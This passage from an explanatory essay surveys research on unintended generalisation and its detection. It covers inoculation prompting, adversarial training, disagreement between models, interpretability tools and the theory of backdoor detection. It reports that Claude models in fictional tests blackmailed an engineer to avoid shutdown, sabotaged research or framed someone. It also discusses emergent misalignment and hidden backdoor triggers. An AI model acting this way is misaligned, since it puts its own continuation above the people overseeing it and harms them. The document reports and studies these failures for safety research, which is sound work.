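Inoculation explains the bad behaviour in the training data, but it also makes the training prompts different from the test prompts. A model might learn the behaviour as fully as it would without inoculation, but show it only when a prompt resembles the training prompts. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that this accounts for part of the reported benefit.

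Riché and Warncke repeated and extended seven earlier experiments, adding prompts that had nothing to do with the unwanted behaviour. In several of the experiments, a fixed irrelevant prompt also reduced the behaviour. When a model learned from bad medical advice, for instance, giving it the role of a chess player during training partly suppressed emergent misalignment. They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, which made it harder for the model to tie its behaviour to one fixed phrase. For insecure code, this removed the benefit. They used fairly weak models and one training run for each condition, and they still think that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds.

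Other evidence is also mixed. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. The inoculation prompts worked better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during the test, which suggests that the effect did not come only from changing the prompt. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt could itself trigger misalignment, as could harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. This triggering was weaker, but still present, when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

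### Good behaviour and the reasons for it

The same ambiguity affects examples of good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct misbehaviour in its Claude models, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong. The rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

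The researchers then generated new responses in which the assistant also discussed its values and why the harmful action would be wrong. Training on these reduced the rate of misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone on the tests, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

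Training carried over better from examples in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens of this advice matched the result of the 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did best in the audit. This would be expected if reasons narrow down the possible explanations of the training data. A refusal to blackmail fits "avoid blackmail in stories like this one" and "don't harm people to get your way" equally well. The stated reason fits the second rule much better, and that rule applies in many more situations. A refusal without a reason also carries little information, because the model already behaved well 78% of the time.

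Conversations about dilemmas were not enough by themselves, and the quality of the answers mattered too. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to match its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The rewriting may have improved more than the reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

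Training on text that contains no example responses to imitate can also help. In one experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers also describe the reverse of inoculation, which places an instruction to be ruthless before very good responses in training. The instruction makes the good behaviour more surprising, and including it reduced misbehaviour further.

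Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of these methods work. Later experience at Anthropic was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Some attempts to correct models' faults have succeeded, however. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in conversations designed to expose misbehaviour, and on larger models. These faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what to correct. Changing a model's character is supposed to help with faults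 that nobody has listed, which is harder to achieve and to check.

### Inference or a shift in existing traits

Another possible explanation for all these results is that fine-tuning strengthens or weakens traits the model already has, without anything like an inference about who would write such examples. If honesty and kindness share part of the network, an example that weakens one may weaken the other. Emergent misalignment would then be more like a side effect than a conclusion drawn from the data.

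Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that scored higher on alignment before fine-tuning deteriorated more. They interpret this as evidence that training on insecure code erodes existing alignment, but note that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. They also cite research in which adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity was enough to cause broad misalignment. This suggests that a single adjustment can change many behaviours, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code makes that adjustment.

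Habits that pass between models also support the trait reading. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied student models trained on answers written by a teacher model. The students picked up confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. Removing the examples for some small sets of prompts left these habits in place, but using a different teacher's answers to the same prompts got rid of them. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data carry the habits. If a reader could find no trace of a habit in the text, it would be hard to say that the student had inferred it from the text's content.

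The two readings overlap, because a network could carry out an inference by shifting its traits. The educational comparison can't fully separate them. A request for insecure code removes the implication of malice, but it also makes the code less surprising, so training shifts every trait less. A better experiment would keep the surprise and the harm equal and change only what the code implies about its author. One set of examples could contain security holes that someone had deliberately hidden, and another could contain beginners' mistakes that are equally serious and equally improbable. If the model infers a motive, the first set should make it more hostile and the second should make it more careless. If its traits shift because the code is harmful, both sets should have similar effects.

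Researchers could also test whether a model has inferred malice from insecure code or whether fine-tuning has shifted one of its traits. They could fine-tune it on the code first, then train it on documents saying that the examples came from a course on spotting security holes. If the model had inferred malice, the documents should partly undo that inference, whereas a shifted trait should persist until further training reverses it. As a control, some models would need to be trained on similar documents about unrelated code, since any text about well-meaning programmers might improve their behaviour.

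Researchers could also have a different model rewrite every example while keeping its meaning. An effect that survived would depend on that meaning, but if it disappeared, it would look more like the habits that teacher models pass on. For reinforcement learning, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Similar measurements during fine-tuning could show whether hostility rises together with insecure coding or, as the saved copies of DeepSeek suggest, mostly after the model has learned the task.

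## How an unintended explanation can be exposed before it does harm

A designer who suspects a shortcut can often remove it by collecting data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. In fine-tuning, asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts can also help. Both remedies depend on knowing what to look for. To find unsuspected shortcuts, researchers search for inputs on which a model fails, compare several models that fit the same data, or examine how a model reaches its answers.

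### Searching for failures and training on them

Christiano proposed a way to harden a learning system against catastrophes before it has to act. It needs a judge who can recognise a catastrophic result during training, though the judge may be too slow to approve every action in later use. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the system on every possible input and have the judge check the results.
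2. If a result is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the system and return to step 1.
3. If no result is catastrophic, let the system handle its next real input.

The search ends only when no input leads to a catastrophe. It does end, because each return to step 1 gives the system a mistake to learn from, and a competent learner needs only a limited number of these. Suppose the system considers every rule of up to 1,100 bits, of which there are fewer than 2^1,101, and answers by majority vote among the rules it has not yet ruled out. Each wrong vote rules out at least half of the remaining rules, since they gave the wrong answer. If the intended rule is on the list, the system can therefore make at most 1,100 mistakes.

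The argument assumes that some way of behaving never leads to a catastrophe. For this to be true, the judge has to assess the system's decisions, not just their outcomes, because some situations turn out badly whatever anyone does. The judge also has to understand those decisions. Christiano suggested that the judge of a powerful system should be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained.

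The exhaustive search in step 1 makes the procedure impractical. There are 2^100 black-and-white pictures of just 10 by 10 pixels, and checking a billion of them a second would take about 40 trillion years. Christiano's practical version replaces the search with a second model, the adversary, which is rewarded for producing inputs that lead to catastrophes. Before each real use, the adversary gets a fixed number of attempts. If one succeeds, the system trains on that case and the adversary starts again. This is called *adversarial training*, and training agents on the mazes where they have the highest regret is a similar method. The proof doesn't apply to adversarial training, because the adversary may miss a catastrophic input that the system later encounters in real use.

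### The injury experiment

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the idea at Redwood Research, using an artificial catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A classifier had to reject any sentence in which a character got hurt, and every injury it let through counted as a catastrophe.

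The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, mostly harmless, from fan fiction and a model's continuations of it. They then ran three rounds of attacks, retraining the classifier after each. In one round, contractors wrote passages by hand that contained an injury but the classifier rated as safe. In another, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the last, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score. The attacks produced 18,910 new training examples. For the comparison, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples so that the retrained classifiers did not benefit from having more data.

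| Measure | Before the attacks | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed on the ordinary test, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The ordinary test showed no difference between the two classifiers, even with 100,033 excerpts. Attackers needed twice as long to find a failure in the final classifier as in the original, but that is a modest gain. A contractor using the tool for eight hours would still find about 18 failures in the final classifier, compared with 37 in the original.

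The remaining failures were generally milder. The worst in a sample of ten failures from the original classifier involved the loss of a character's only hand, while the worst in a sample from the final one implied that somebody's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the final classifier with different strategies from the contractors', they found failures that involved direct injuries. Attacks on the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that the training had left old faults in place rather than created new ones.

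Much of the system's reliability came from a strict threshold. The classifier rejected any sentence with an injury score above about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This hardly affected the quality of the stories because the language model could always write another sentence, whereas a self-driving car has no such easy alternative.

Ziegler and colleagues relied on people to attack the classifier because they had not managed to train a language model to do it. Searching has since become easier to automate, as the 2025 search for strings that fool AI judges showed. But repairs tend to leave other failures behind. New opponents beat the Go program even after nine rounds of adversarial training, and models that had learned from insecure code could still misbehave after further training on good behaviour.

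### Searching over descriptions

Some harmful inputs are easy to recognise but nearly impossible to produce. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but nobody has published them, so an adversary can't write the input. Somebody might publish them after the model is in use, and the model could then receive that input.

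Christiano therefore proposed letting the adversary describe an input without writing it, for instance as "a message that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, such as a version of the model with more time and assistance, then estimates whether the model would misbehave on inputs that fit the description. In one version of the proposal, the penalty in training for a description α is

P(α) × P(model misbehaves | α),

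where P(α) is the probability that an input in real use fits the description. The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes misbehaviour. It can therefore never exceed the model's total probability of misbehaving, and it equals that total if the description covers every harmful input.

If one message in a million contains the factors and the model always misbehaves on those messages, the penalty is 0.000001. The description "any message" would give the same penalty, but the overseer would then have to notice a one-in-a-million fault instead of one that occurs every time. Multiplying by P(α) also stops the adversary from winning with an unfair description such as "whatever would make this model do harm", because hardly any real input would fit that description if the model were safe.

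The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can write, so it has to use the model's internal workings to predict how the model would behave. Training against the overseer's verdict might also produce a model that merely looks acceptable to the overseer, which would be another unintended explanation.

### Answering only when the rules agree

Another way to avoid errors is to keep every rule that fits the data and ask a person when the rules conflict. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a learner that must never give a wrong answer but may say "I don't know" a limited number of times. After each "I don't know", it sees the right answer. Both requirements apply even if an opponent chooses the inputs, so the guarantee doesn't depend on later inputs resembling earlier ones.

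A simple method works when the list of candidate rules is finite and the labels contain no errors. The learner computes each remaining rule's answer to the new input. If the answers are all the same, it outputs that answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", receives the label and discards every rule that got it wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, so a learner that starts with H rules gives that response at most H − 1 times.

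In the stars-and-moons example, suppose the list contains the rules "go by shape" and "go by position". They agree on every training picture, so the learner can classify ordinary inputs without requesting a label. When a star appears at the top left, one rule gives "star" and the other "moon", so the learner requests a label. The label "star" eliminates the position rule, and the learner then classifies every picture correctly. If the list also contains the pixel-counting rule, the learner may need one more label, for example for an enlarged moon. Nobody has to anticipate the ambiguity, because the learner detects it when the rules disagree on a new picture.

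The learner may need to ask about only a small fraction of cases. Li and colleagues describe a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever they are present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars, there are 380 pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 379 questions to predict fights for all 1,048,576 possible groups. The paper also shows how guessing can hide a mistake. In a route-finding task, a learner that guesses the cost of unfamiliar roads may settle on a route with a cost of 13 and never discover one with a cost of 12, because it never travels the roads that would correct its guess.

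Taylor and colleagues considered this method in 2016 for identifying ambiguities in training data. In their version of the tank story, a learner could keep one rule based on the type of tank and another based on brightness, and ask about the first bright picture of an American tank. An *active learner* could find or generate such a picture before the system is in use. They rejected a weaker guarantee, in which a system gives a set of possible labels that includes the right one 95% of the time, because a single error might be unacceptable.

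The method has two serious limits. First, it is efficient only for small lists and other simple classes of rules. Suppose the answer is yes only if certain features are all present, and there are 40 possible features. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong can need about 2^20 questions, roughly a million. Second, the right rule must be on the list. If a list contains only position and pixel count, both rules give "moon" for a small star at the top left, so the learner answers wrongly without asking. The talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that no learner can hold a complete account of the real world among its hypotheses.

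Allowing a learner a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of questions it must ask. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum analyse this trade-off in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010). Suppose a list contains a million rules with yes-or-no answers, and the learner may be wrong once. It can accept the majority answer when fewer than 1,000 rules disagree, and ask otherwise. Until it makes a mistake, each question removes at least 1,000 rules, so it asks at most 1,000 questions. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, which need fewer than 1,000 further questions. Allowing one mistake therefore cuts the maximum from 999,999 questions to under 2,000. But that mistake would occur on an input where most of the rules share an error, as happens when many of them use the same shortcut.

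### Training models to disagree

Nobody can list every rule that a neural network could learn, so researchers train a few networks as examples of the possible rules. But networks trained in the ordinary way with different random seeds often learn the same shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead trained a network with several outputs, or "heads", that had to agree with the labels but make different predictions on a separate set of unlabelled pictures.

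The method penalises the *mutual information* between two heads' answers to the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Suppose stars and moons appear equally often in every corner of these pictures. If both heads go by position, one answer fully determines the other, and the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69. If one head goes by shape and the other by position, it is 0. The method does not simply reward disagreement, because two heads that always give opposite answers can be using the same feature, and their mutual information would also be 0.69.

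A person then labels the pictures on which the heads differ most, and the designer keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of the Waterbirds photographs in which the background always matched the bird during training. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Combining two ordinary networks gave 34.8%, and using labels to choose between two such networks gave only 36.0%, because neither had learned the intended rule well. Their method, with two heads and 16 labels, reached 82.4%.

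The method did not bring the same gain on every task. On a task with celebrity photographs, it got 55.0% on the worst group, while an existing method got 81.1% when researchers tuned it with group labels. The method also needs unlabelled pictures that include distinguishing inputs. If no star appears at the top left in either collection, nothing in the data leads the heads to separate shape from position.

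Two heads may also be too few. Teney and colleagues argue that photographs contain many more than two features that predict the labels. Their method forces models to respond to different changes in the input. Most possible changes never occur in natural photographs, so two models could differ only in how they respond to those changes and still give the same answers to every real picture. The method therefore also penalises sensitivity to unnatural changes. The designer still needs outside information to choose among the resulting models.

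More recent work applies the idea to models that adapt while in use. Some image classifiers adjust to new conditions without labels, by changing a few weights to make their answers more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran one such method five times on badly blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The runs ended with almost the same average uncertainty, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The most confident run had the second-lowest accuracy.

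They then adapted several copies of the classifier at once and averaged the answers. On the blurred photographs, this raised average accuracy from 38.4% to 47.2%, and penalising copies for giving similar answers raised it to 54.8%. Across 15 kinds of damage, the gain was smaller, from 60.6% to 63.4%. Keeping several hypotheses clearly helps here, but averaging doesn't flag the pictures on which they conflict. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) proposes sending a case to a person if equally accurate models disagree about it or about very similar cases.

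### When every model misses the same thing

Comparing models can't reveal an error that they all make. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (December 2026), Khan and Šiljak trained three networks to predict how a T-shaped block would move when a simulated robot pushed it, then tested whether disagreement between the networks warned of large errors. Under ordinary conditions, disagreement was a fair guide for predictions one step ahead. Over longer predictions, which robots use for planning, it became little better than chance.

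The researchers then made the floor slippery. The networks' error rose to 2.79 times normal, but their disagreement fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery-floor runs. A change in the lighting, which had no effect on how the block moved, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

Further experiments traced the failure to the information the networks had learned to use. They received the speed of the robot's arm directly and did not use the block's response to earlier pushes, so none of them represented the change in friction. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied group of the same networks wouldn't help, and that the networks would have to be redesigned to use the block's response. Comparing each prediction with what the camera showed next worked better, because the difference between them roughly doubled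 on the slippery floor, but the robot gets this warning only after it has acted.

Disagreement between models can also be a poor way to choose cases for review, even when it contains some information. In simulations for *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026), reviewers caught fewer errors by checking the cases with the most disagreement than by checking the same number of cases where the models' average answer was most uncertain. Developers can remove the disagreement without fixing its cause. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a way to edit models until they almost always agree, but acknowledges that reconciling pairs of models does not directly correct a bias they share.

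### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's workings could reveal a shortcut even without an input on which the shortcut and the intended explanation give different answers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of tool meant to show why a model gave an answer. One kind highlights the pixels that mattered most. Another measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. The third lists the training examples that most influenced an answer.

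The researchers planted cues in photographs of dogs and in X-rays so that they would know the right explanation. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they added the cue to pictures the model had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these moved to the cue's class, they counted the model as defective. They then compared explanations from defective and normal models.

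Tools that highlight pixels or name concepts could reveal the cue when the researchers knew about it and it was easy to see. They did less well when the cue was a blurred background. When users did not know the cue and looked only at pictures without it, none of the tools could conclusively separate defective models from normal ones. Highlighting also produced false alarms by marking the tag as important for models that did not rely on it.

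A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, gave similar results. Participants saw a dog classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they would be to recommend using it. None of the explanation tools was effective for participants who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts. Among those who had, only the tool based on named concepts helped, and only when the cues were visible.

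These results fit how the tools work. A highlighted picture of a star doesn't show whether the network used the star's shape or its position, since the same pixels carry both. A concept-based tool can test for position only if someone thinks to name position as a concept. Someone who already suspects the hospital tag could test it more directly by pasting it onto other X-rays and checking whether the network's answers change, as the researchers did.

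*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It argues that some tools may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of tool. Explanations can also be more useful when there are several models to compare. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues joined a picture of a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and either one predicted the label. Highlighting showed that one of the model's heads used the digit and the other used the vehicle. A person who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose the right head from a single training picture, without any distinguishing input.

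Newer methods that detect planted backdoors from a network's internals may not detect shortcuts, because a network that uses a shortcut for every answer has no second mechanism to find.

### Limits on finding a hidden change

Full access to a model doesn't guarantee finding what is hidden in it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this problem as a mathematical game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a source of inputs and a rule f that gives yes-or-no answers. One input is then drawn at random as the trigger, and the attacker produces an altered rule f* that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which. The defender can read the whole rule and see its answers to random inputs.

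A defender with unlimited computing power can relearn the suspect rule from random examples and compare the two rules' answers on the input in question. The examples rarely include an input on which f* differs from f, so the relearned rule usually agrees with f. If the two answers differ, the input is probably the trigger.

How well this works depends on the *VC dimension*, d, of the class of rules the attacker may use. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. Relearning from about m examples gives the wrong answer with a probability of at most d/m, and the chance that the examples include an altered input is at most mε. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, using 30,000 examples limits these risks to about 3.3% and 3%. Repeating the process many times and taking a majority vote lowers the chance of failure further.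 Christiano and colleagues prove that the lowest possible chance of failure is proportional to d × ε, until it reaches the 50% chance of failure from guessing.

The result is less encouraging when computing power is limited, because under certain cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can defend the class of all programs of moderate size. The proof uses a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Simpler rules can be easy to defend. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, can be defended in no more time than it takes to run the tree once, provided the inputs are uniformly random.

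This rules out a method that works on every possible model, but ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble a network, so the networks developers use may be easier to read. The defence by relearning is weaker against shortcuts than against backdoors. It finds a trigger because the suspect answer differs from what a new learner would infer from ordinary examples. But if a network has learned to sort stars and moons by position, a new network trained on the same pictures will probably learn position too, and comparing the two won't expose the shortcut.

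### What each approach needs

Searching for failures requires a judge who can label unusual inputs correctly. Comparing models requires at least one that has learned something close to the intended rule. Inspecting a model's internal workings requires that people or their tools can interpret them. The table applies these requirements to three errors.

| Error | Search and retrain | Compare several models | Look inside |
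|---|---|---|---|
| A network calls a star in a moon's corner a moon | Works if the search produces the picture | Works if one model goes by shape | Works if somebody thinks to test for position |
| A model approves code with a fault that its human judge can't see | Fails, because the judge approves the code too | Can flag the code, but the judge's label favours the wrong model | May work if the model represents the fault |
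| A model misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 | Fails unless the search uses descriptions | Works if another model lacks the trigger, but only once the factors appear | May work, but no efficient method works on every program |

The approaches can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Comparing models can turn up an unusual picture on which they disagree, one that a search would take too long to find, and a person then settles which model is right by labeling it. If the person can't judge the picture, evidence from inside the models may still show which features each one used.

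In the code example, the engineer's label would eliminate the honest model. When models disagree, the developer would therefore need to investigate further, for instance by running the program on a list with more than a billion entries, instead of letting the engineer settle the disagreement.
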